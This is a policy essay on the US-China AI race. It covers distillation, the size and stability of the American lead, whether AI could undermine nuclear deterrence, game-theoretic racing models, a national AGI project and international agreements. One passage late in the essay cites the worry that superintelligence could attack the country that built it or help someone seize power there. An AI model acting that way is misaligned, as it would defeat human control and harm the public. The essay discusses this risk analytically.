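The Chinese models in these comparisons learned partly from American ones. According to SCSP, Anthropic has counted at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to four Chinese companies, most of them to Alibaba. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

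The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. Abiri uses a similar figure but says the full cost was probably much higher.

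The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 first came out. GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions, so it can't explain the breakthrough of January 2025.

Others think distillation explains less. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese companies' papers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicts that DeepSeek's use of Claude will have a negligible effect on its next model, but describes much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax.

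*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that itself uses distillation, explains why copied answers are of limited help to a follower. Developers mostly use them to give a model a good starting point. The big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the follower has to do that training itself. The author suspects that Chinese companies copy from models because it is much cheaper than paying human experts, and that they could switch to Chinese experts if they had to.

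According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), distillation can't directly push the frontier forward, because it needs a better model to learn from, but it can spread new abilities faster even when the original model is closed. A follower therefore can't overtake the leader by distillation, and the leader is more likely to face a persistent follower close behind than to lose first place suddenly.

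### A lead that stays the same size

Copying can hold a follower at a roughly constant distance behind the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a follower that does some research of its own and also closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month by copying. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy.

If the leader moved at a steady pace, such a follower would settle a little over nine months behind, even if it did no research of its own. It would gain on the leader if it started further back than that, and lose ground if it started closer. This might be why the average Chinese lag has stayed around seven months since 2023, although a steady flow of American chips could have the same effect. If the leader halved the rate of copying, a follower that did no research would settle about 19 months behind.

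If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. In his main example, Gan assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, a figure he takes from AI Futures Project. He fits the rate of copying to that figure, which implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. If Chinese companies do most of the work themselves, they should catch up sooner. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

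### Copying with fewer chips

Supporters of chip controls can accept nearly everything Abiri says about copying and still expect the lead to last. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up for the shortfall. Inventing better methods probably won't be enough, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and the richest companies can also hire the best researchers.

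Followers gain more from imitating published or leaked methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader worked on the next one.

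Distillation is the method most likely to help the follower more than the leader. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one of them scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, where the same model scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and a much smaller one scored only 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

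That guess fits the measured lag surprisingly well. If methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power should be about 20 months behind. If distillation shrinks that tenfold gap three- to fivefold, the lag falls to between six and ten months. Both inputs are rough, so the match may be a coincidence.

A leader could try to get the longer lead back by keeping its best models to itself. It would lose sales, and so some of the money for new chips and some of the experience gained from millions of users, which drive two of Sytsma's loops. It could make up for this if the models were good enough at AI research to be worth more inside the company than outside. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the benefit of using one's own AI for research was noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The company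 with more chips could then run more AI researchers, and the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

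## Whether better AI could be turned into military dominance in time

Even a growing AI lead gives a country no power over a nuclear-armed rival until it produces something the country can use or credibly threaten to use. Engineers have to design a weapon or method, test it and, if it is physical, manufacture enough of it. The armed forces have to learn to use it, and a political leader has to be willing to rely on it. All of this has to happen before the rival can protect itself.

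The table gives invented durations, in months, for a cyber operation against a rival's military networks, for using AI to find the rival's weapons in intelligence the country already collects, and for building a national missile defence.

| Step | Cyber operation | Intelligence analysis | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Testing | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Production | 0 | 0 | 36 |
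| Fielding and training | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Decision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 9 | 60 |

Suppose North is eight months ahead of South, roughly the American lead that CAISI measured in April 2026. North's cyber operation is ready four months before South has comparable AI. Its intelligence analysis is ready one month after South catches up, and its missile defence more than four years after. Even if AI eliminated the time needed for every other step, production would still take three years.

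South also needs time to respond, so it isn't automatically safe. If it could respond only by building the same missile defence, North would finish eight months earlier. But South only has to make sure that some of its missiles would get through, which is usually quicker than stopping all of North's. If this takes South 24 months once it has comparable AI, North's lead has to be longer than 36 months (60 minus 24), and longer still if South starts work as soon as it sees North building.

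### What a disarming attack would require

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if the leap in military capability were extremely rapid and undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Horowitz (2026) also argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will depend on their second-strike capabilities (their ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate).

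Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those capabilities. Researchers at RAND treat something like this as a possibility to plan for. Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate in 2025 that AGI presents five hard national security problems, and he listed "wonder weapons" first. He asked what would happen to the balance between cyber attack and defence if someone could summon a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human ones. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him saying that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden appearance of such a weapon. His warning doesn't include an estimate of how long a lead would have to be.

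Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are more sceptical. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, they considered whether AI would end mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, they described three ways a country could end it: destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks that would order retaliation, or building defences that could stop the surviving missiles. They think AI could help with all three, but each would remain extremely difficult. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could lose its largest cities.

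### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

In the optimistic case for the attacker, AI tracks submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, and finds truck-mounted missile launchers by searching images that human analysts don't have time to examine. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate submerged submarines could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

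The launchers look like the easier target. Winter-Levy calls finding them a classic pattern-recognition problem and says AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. Submarines are harder to find because they are quiet and the ocean is enormous, noisy and opaque to radar. Similarly, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, better sensors can't overcome the physical limits on how much information travels through seawater. Winter-Levy also cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

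AI can also help the side that is hiding. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that AI might favour misdirection over the complete view of the battlefield that American planners had wanted for decades. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has developed this idea. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his picture of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would help deterrence survive, with the fears of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

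Many defensive measures don't require advanced AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks. A country several years behind in AI could still use these, so a longer lead doesn't automatically give the leading country a better chance of finding every target.

A more recent RAND study, described in MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examines four contests that AI could change: hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need to win the contest between hiding and finding almost completely, and probably the cyber contest at the same time.

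### Missile defence and the cost of building it

The search would be less demanding if a defence could stop the last few missiles. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. An attacker can also add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could reverse this cost advantage. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, even without progress in robotics. The leader could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI still paid the old prices. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it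 costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack.

That example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring it down only to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even a tenfold cost cut looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration and sales. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce production costs by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks large savings are possible there, because a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain parts worth a few thousand, but he has less evidence for this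 than for the rest of his case.

His argument also depends on a long lead. A rival eight months behind would get the same cheap engineering well before the leader had finished building, and could spend the savings on more missiles.

### Disabling the command system

A cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders would need no factories, which makes it the most plausible route for a country with a short lead. Winter-Levy calls it the biggest area of uncertainty. He thinks vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, but that exploiting them would mostly give attackers time to find and destroy the weapons.

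Nuclear powers have prepared for the loss of their commanders. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

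An attacker couldn't rehearse against the real networks, because the target might mistake a test for the start of a war. It would have to practise on a model of them, though their details are among the target's most closely guarded secrets. Months might be enough to prepare the operation, but the attacker would still have little assurance that it would work.

### Can the defender adapt in time?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect threatened countries to respond to each advance, as they did throughout the Cold War. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* also raises the possibility that rivals could use the same technologies to restore the balance, although it isn't yet clear how.

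The defender's own weapons programmes are slow, however. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that work on America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They doubt that a country could keep its existing deterrent ahead of AI-driven threats at that pace, and think it would be safer to prepare many different ways of retaliating. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

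Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine, in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would have advanced as much as it ordinarily would in a century. Before the last Columbia-class submarine first went to sea, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

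This shows how badly a long-lived weapon could age. But after a century of progress in the science of sensing, the attacker would still have to build a working sensor network across the oceans, through the same sort of slow procurement. If that took ten years, the defender would have that long to change how it used its submarines or to rely on something else.

The defender has less warning when the attacker improves its software. Winter-Levy notes that a rival could see new sensors and missile defences going up, but might not notice if American AI suddenly became much better at analysing data the United States already had. He accepts that a very fast transition could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" before other countries adapted.

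Such a window has a precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. According to Winter-Levy, though, it could never track them well enough to destroy them all.

### Would a government rely on it?

Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He would have to believe them and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons in an attack that nobody could test beforehand, even though his own country could be destroyed if they were wrong.

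Pimpale thinks such an attack might become easier to contemplate, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He suggests that deaths in the target country might then fall from millions to tens of thousands. But fewer people would die only if the attack succeeded, and the main deterrent is what would happen if it failed.

Destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons might still matter, even if some survived. Many academic strategists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would devastate the United States. American policy has long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that believed it could limit the damage might make bolder threats, and its rival might give way. That would be an advantage, but few people would call the loss of two cities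 acceptable.

A country that remains vulnerable to nuclear retaliation may gain less from other kinds of superiority than their size suggests. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they still have little ability to make it give up anything it considers vital.

### How fast armed forces adopt AI

Anthropic writes that a government could field a new model, such as one better at coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". In ChinAI, Ding traces this figure to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers have shortened the cycle of designing and testing weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. In his own research, he found that electricity took decades to change armed forces and mattered most in communications, transport and logistics.

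The Cipher Brief takes almost the opposite view to Anthropic's. It puts the American lead at three to seven months and calls this effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into something people trust in operations. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing an army that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

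Both sides can be right because they describe different tasks. A drone unit already at war can load new software in weeks, but an army that wants to reorganise its planning, supply and command around AI has far more to change.

The Pentagon is trying to adopt AI faster. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, describes a directive to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He thinks the speed of adoption will decide who has the advantage, but sees serious obstacles. Ships, aircraft and forward bases may have no connection to a data centre and too little computing power to run the best models. The army also trains officers in AI and then promotes them less often than their peers.

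Differences in adoption speed could easily outweigh a short lead. If North is eight months ahead but needs 36 months to adopt a new system, while South needs only 24, South will be using its version four months before North does.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

US intelligence agencies wrote in their March 2026 threat assessment that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief. The largest example so far is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which had begun a few weeks earlier. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets there in 24 hours.

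According to press reports, the system ran Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had signed its $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, less than eight months before the war. This suggests that armed forces can add a new model to an existing system within months. But Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017, so the system around the model took years to develop.

The speed didn't prevent a mistaken strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence. Whether or not that was the cause, old information about a location would be just as serious a problem in an attack on mobile missiles, which militaries move so that such information goes out of date.

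Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States was far stronger even before it used any AI. Striking 1,000 targets in a day is evidence of a fast targeting process, but it is very little evidence of whether the same process could find every Chinese launcher and submarine, or whether an American president would risk losing several cities by relying on it.

### How long a lead each route would need

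The lead lengths in the next table are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They cover only whether the leader could be ready in time, not whether the attack would succeed.

| Route | Slowest step | Lead that might give enough time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on command networks | Gaining access and testing | A few months | It may only delay retaliation |
| Better analysis of existing intelligence | Getting commanders to trust it | Several months to two years | The attacker has to find nearly everything |
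| AI throughout the armed forces | Reorganisation and training | Several years | Nuclear retaliation remains possible |
| New sensor networks and missile defences | Construction | Three years or more | The rival can see them and respond |

The measured American lead of four to eight months is long enough for a cyber operation and perhaps for a breakthrough in analysing intelligence. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would leave more time for the intelligence breakthrough. Neither is long enough for the large construction projects in Pimpale's argument unless building becomes much faster than it is today. A sudden wonder weapon of the kind Mitre warns about could need a shorter lead than any of these, but nobody can estimate how long it would take to develop because it hasn't been conceived yet.

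Faster production could shorten the lead required. In the missile defence example, North needed 60 months to build and South 24 months to respond, so North needed a lead of more than 36 months. If AI and robots let both countries work three times as fast, North would need 20 months and South eight, so a lead of just over 12 months would be enough. If South instead had a cheap response that it could complete in two months, North would need a lead of more than 18 months.

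## How the assumed lead bears on racing, a national project or an agreement

A country that thinks a lead of a few months would let it dominate its rival has a strong reason to race. If it thinks it would need a three-year lead and has only eight months, racing brings most of the same dangers for little reward. Advice to governments therefore depends on the lead the adviser assumes and on how much better they think it is to come first than second.

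### Racing as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a small mathematical model in which two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. That country receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from using the technology later.

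If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops below 50%, to *x*. If either accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. A cautious country has a 25% chance of coming first against an accelerating one, and the expected harm is 10. Each cell gives North's payoff and then South's.

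| Large first-mover advantage | South is cautious | South accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| North is cautious | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| North accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

North does better if it accelerates, whatever South does, since it gets 70 instead of 60 if South is cautious and 50 instead of 30 if South accelerates. South reasons the same way, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by both being cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950.

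Now suppose coming first is worth only 70 and coming second is worth 50, with everything else unchanged.

| Small first-mover advantage | South is cautious | South accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| North is cautious | 60, 60 | 45, 55 |
| North accelerates | 55, 45 | 50, 50 |

North now loses 5 by accelerating against a cautious South, so if both countries are cautious, neither wants to change. But if North expects South to accelerate, it will still accelerate too. The countries mainly need to be confident about each other's plans, and Abraham and colleagues think this would require ways to verify those plans.

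Racing is the better choice against a cautious rival if *(0.5 − x)(A − B)*, the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is, exceeds the expected harm *c*. The product is 20 with the large advantage and 5 with the small one, and *c* is 10, so racing is better only with the large advantage.

In this model, staying cautious is never the best reply to a rival that races, because the harm is the same whether one country races or both do. That assumption seems doubtful, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that others could change. If two racing countries caused twice as much harm as one, a country with a small first-mover advantage would get 45 by staying cautious against a racing rival and only 40 by racing too. It should then be cautious whatever the rival did. With the large advantage, it would still race against a racing rival, because it would get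 40 by racing and only 30 by staying cautious.

The model also assumes that both governments value first place equally. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI and mainly want to use AI throughout the economy. If so, China might see a small advantage in coming first while the United States sees a large one. The United States would then accelerate whatever China did, and China, expecting this, would accelerate too, even if it didn't believe a lead would be decisive.

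### Adding an existing lead

The two countries in RAND's model start level, so the model can't directly show the effect of an existing lead. The next table adds a lead, using invented probabilities. Coming first is again worth 100, coming second 20, and the expected harm is 10. The last two columns show what each country gains by accelerating while the other stays cautious.

| North's starting position | North's chance of being first if both are cautious | If only North accelerates | If only South accelerates | North's gain | South's gain |
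|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with South | 50% | 75% | 25% | +10 | +10 |
| Moderately ahead | 80% | 90% | 60% | −2 | +6 |
| Far ahead | 97% | 99% | 92% | −8.4 | −6 |

If North is moderately ahead, it has no reason to start a race, but South does. If South starts one, North would join in to protect its position. If North is far ahead, acceleration changes the odds so little that neither country gains from it.

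With these numbers, racing is most tempting when North and South are close. That is a reasonable argument for North to try to get a long lead early, if it can do so, for example by stopping theft, without the haste that causes the harm. But the calculation leaves out the possibility that South, seeing no chance of winning, attacks North's project instead.

### Choosing again every year

Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly whether to race or be cautious until AGI arrives. Suppose the countries have agreed to be cautious, and if either cheats, both will race from then on. The country that cheats gets better odds for only one round before the other responds.

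If the first-mover advantage is large and each round lasts a year, a 10% chance of AGI arriving in any year reduces the temptation to cheat from 20 to 2. A 50% chance reduces it only to 10, which is as large as the expected harm. So an agreement is harder to keep when AGI looks close. The agreement also fails if a country can cheat for several years before anyone notices, or if accelerating brings in a lot of extra money.

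Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gets a bleaker result from another RAND model of the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding wonder weapons, repeated choices and pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

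Repetition can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes things worse in Root's. Neither result is good evidence of what real governments would do. In both models, though, the countries are more likely to cooperate if they fear a shared disaster more than they value winning.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, adds the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. Its author, who teaches philosophy, asks whether a country should build it if its rival has agreed to pause. The country gains *W* if the system is aligned and suffers a disaster of size *D* if it isn't. Building makes sense only if the probability of disaster is below *W / (W + D)*. That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

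The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be or on the odds of winning it. So a country that is sure its rival has stopped can ignore the size of its lead, unless a longer lead would make winning more valuable. Few governments would be that sure, so most of the argument is about verification.

### Making second place less dangerous

A government could also make coming second less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, aims to help the United States avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible. They describe it as neither a way to win the race nor a way to slow it down. They would make American AI more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

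In Abraham and colleagues' model, the strategy raises *B*, the value of coming second. If coming first is worth 100, raising *B* from 20 to anything above 60 removes the reason to race against a cautious rival. A strong enough American defence might also lower *A* for China, which would gain less by getting AGI first.

This advice seems sensible for a government that doesn't know how large a decisive lead is, since the preparations would be useful under most estimates. It helps least if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could be enough, because new defences take years to build. A country two months behind during an intelligence explosion would have to rely on the defences it had already finished.

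### What participants chose in RAND's exercise

RAND has also used an exercise called Two Moonshots to study how people respond when they have to make a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support. Someone playing the National Security Advisor led a discussion of what to recommend to the President.

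Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how to treat China. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require the government to bypass its usual procedures. The more seriously participants took that advantage, the more willing they were to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China.

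Participants who worried more about safety would consider giving up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Nobody in the exercise could settle which group was right. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a new AGI system brought a lasting advantage, but they had to make recommendations without knowing. They also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were believable.

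### What a national project would add

Mike Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, estimated that the Manhattan-style programme the commission proposed in 2024 would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over a period of years, according to The Washington Times (2025). That is at most 15% of what China spends in the Two Moonshots scenario. It wouldn't buy much of a lead in computing power, so the programme would have to help mostly by coordinating AI companies or protecting their work.

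In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he doesn't think a start-up can handle superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) emphasises espionage and sabotage, and describes all the leading American AI companies as almost certainly penetrated by China. If that is correct, better security could preserve more of the lead than extra chips would add. If the government pooled the companies' work before fixing their security, a spy could find their secrets in one place.

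In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, pooling other companies' computing power under OpenBrain raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, while its Chinese rival has 10%. The table is again based on Amodei's guess that methods improve fourfold each year, and on the assumption that both sides' methods are equally good.

| | Before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's advantage in computing power | 2 times | 5 times |
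| Lead if the rival's computing power stays the same | 6 months | 14 months |
| Lead if the rival's computing power doubles each year | 4 months | 9 months |

Pooling chips adds about five to eight months to the lead, and this gain would appear gradually as OpenBrain used the extra chips. If AI research methods were improving sixteenfold a year, pooling would add at most four months.

Whether pooling chips is worthwhile depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If two months is enough, OpenBrain already has that lead, and security matters more than extra chips. If 12 months is needed, pooling could lengthen the project's lead enough. If three years is needed, the project's lead would still be far too short, and the attempt would still have all its drawbacks.

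Pooling also gives more time for safety work, even if it makes nobody faster. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one, merging the two American companies would let them pause for up to nine months instead of three. But the government could get the same nine months by making all American companies pause together, without merging them into one project.

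### What a national project would cost

A merger would take time. Researchers would need clearances, engineers would have to make different companies' systems work together, and some people would leave. If this caused a four-month delay, it would cancel at least half of the gain in the table.

China would also respond. Participants in Two Moonshots had to decide how to respond to news of a Chinese crash programme, and Chinese officials would face the same decision after an American announcement. If they raised their project's share of world computing power from 10% to 20%, OpenBrain would have only two and a half times as much. On the simpler calculation, its lead would be eight months instead of 14, two months longer than before pooling. China may not be able to find that many chips, but it could also respond with more spying or sabotage.

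Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch mistakes. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to publish everything except their model weights, so that others can "check the AI company's homework", he told Axios (*First look*, 2026). A national project would keep nearly everything secret. That might keep China from copying its methods, but fewer independent researchers could examine how it trained its systems or what aims it gave them.

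The most serious drawback of a single national project is probably the concentration of power. Forethought has argued against merging Western AGI development into one project, mainly for this reason, and considers the effects on security and on the race with China unclear. When several companies have similar systems, the others can expose or resist a company that tries to misuse its system, but whoever controls a single project has no domestic competitor.

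This drawback grows with the value of the lead. Control of the project is an important government job if superintelligence brings only better terms in trade negotiations, but it could decide who rules the United States if superintelligence brings the power to defeat any army. People who make the strongest claims about what a short lead would bring therefore have the most reason both to want a national project and to worry about one.

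### Bargaining from ahead

Some people want a longer lead partly because they think it would help the United States reach an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. Seven aim to extend the American lead, which would give the country more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

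IFP puts the present lead over China at about eight months and the advantage in computing power at roughly ten times. Tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to well over 100 times, which IFP expects would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation could add about seven more, by an industry estimate, and in the best case the total might exceed two years. Anthropic expects its target lead to help engage Chinese experts on safety.

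A smaller lead could just as plausibly make a deal easier, because a country that expects to win has little reason to stop, whereas if the chances are even, both countries have the same reason to be afraid.

Abraham and colleagues' model gives a way to compare the two arguments. Suppose again that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 10. The two sides then have 120 to share if both are cautious, but only 100 if they race. The table shows the least each side would accept instead of racing.

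| North's chance of winning a race | Least North would accept | Least South would accept | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 74 | 26 | 20 |
| 95% | 86 | 14 | 20 |

In this calculation, a longer lead gets North better terms but doesn't change how much there is to bargain over, so it makes an agreement neither more nor less likely. If neither side led, both could accept an equal split of 60 each. If North had an 80% chance of winning, it would refuse an equal split, and South would have to offer something extra, such as trade concessions or a larger share of the computing power.

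Disagreement about the lead hurts the chances of a deal much more. If North thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and South thinks the chances are even, North wants at least 74 and South at least 50. Together they want at least 124, but only 120 is available. Both could prefer a fair deal to a race and still fail to agree. The wide differences between published measurements of the American lead therefore make negotiation harder, as well as planning.

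### Giving up the lead in return for a deal

The most detailed proposal for an agreement requires the United States to let China catch up. In *AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, the two governments register nearly all of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each can inspect. They then set a limit on AI capability and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

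China might accept an agreement because it is losing, and an enforced tie would be in its favour, according to Astral Codex Ten. The plan assumes that each side cheats as much as it can. AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Even if countries had equal AI systems, one could regain a lead through faster economic growth. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore also limits very fast growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

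Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a partial precedent, since a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the leader has more reason for restraint with AI, because superintelligence could attack the country that has it and would be excellent for seizing power there. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to attack their own country and aren't much use for seizing power at home. An American government might accept a tie for those reasons even if it expected to beat China.

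According to 80,000 Hours, the plan's authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it did. Friedman quotes a lower range of 3% to 15% in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He also quotes the authors' estimate that the agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

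If the deal collapsed, the United States would no longer be eight months ahead, because companies would have published their research and China would have reached the common limit. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose that each side then destroy the chips added since the deal. To make this possible without a war, they suggest kill switches under the rival's control, or building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Destroying the chips might restore the earlier American advantage in chips, but China would keep what it had learned.

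How much this matters again depends on the assumed value of the lead. Someone who thinks eight months could decide a war would be risking an enormous advantage on an agreement with nearly even odds of failing. Someone who thinks a decisive lead would have to be several years long would mostly be giving up eight months of time for safety work, while the agreement could provide ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft text, lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback of the agreement but argues for accepting it because the alternative is a more dangerous race.

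### Is there a deal both governments would accept?

Friedman thinks the size of the lead would itself prevent an agreement. Access to research and time to catch up would attract China to a deal, but these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman also says that inspections can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but can't give it a reason to go on keeping them as the balance of power changes.

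This objection is strong against the full plan but weaker against having any deal at all. In the bargaining example, an 80% chance of winning still left room for terms between a tie and American dominance. The harder problem is finding something that North can keep, South can trust, and neither can easily take back. Chips may be suitable because governments can count them, and an agreement could fix each country's share without making the shares equal.

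Friedman also doubts that data centres built to be easy to destroy would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, whereas vulnerable data centres would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. He would start with smaller steps, including notifications, shared tests for specific dangerous abilities, crisis hotlines, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

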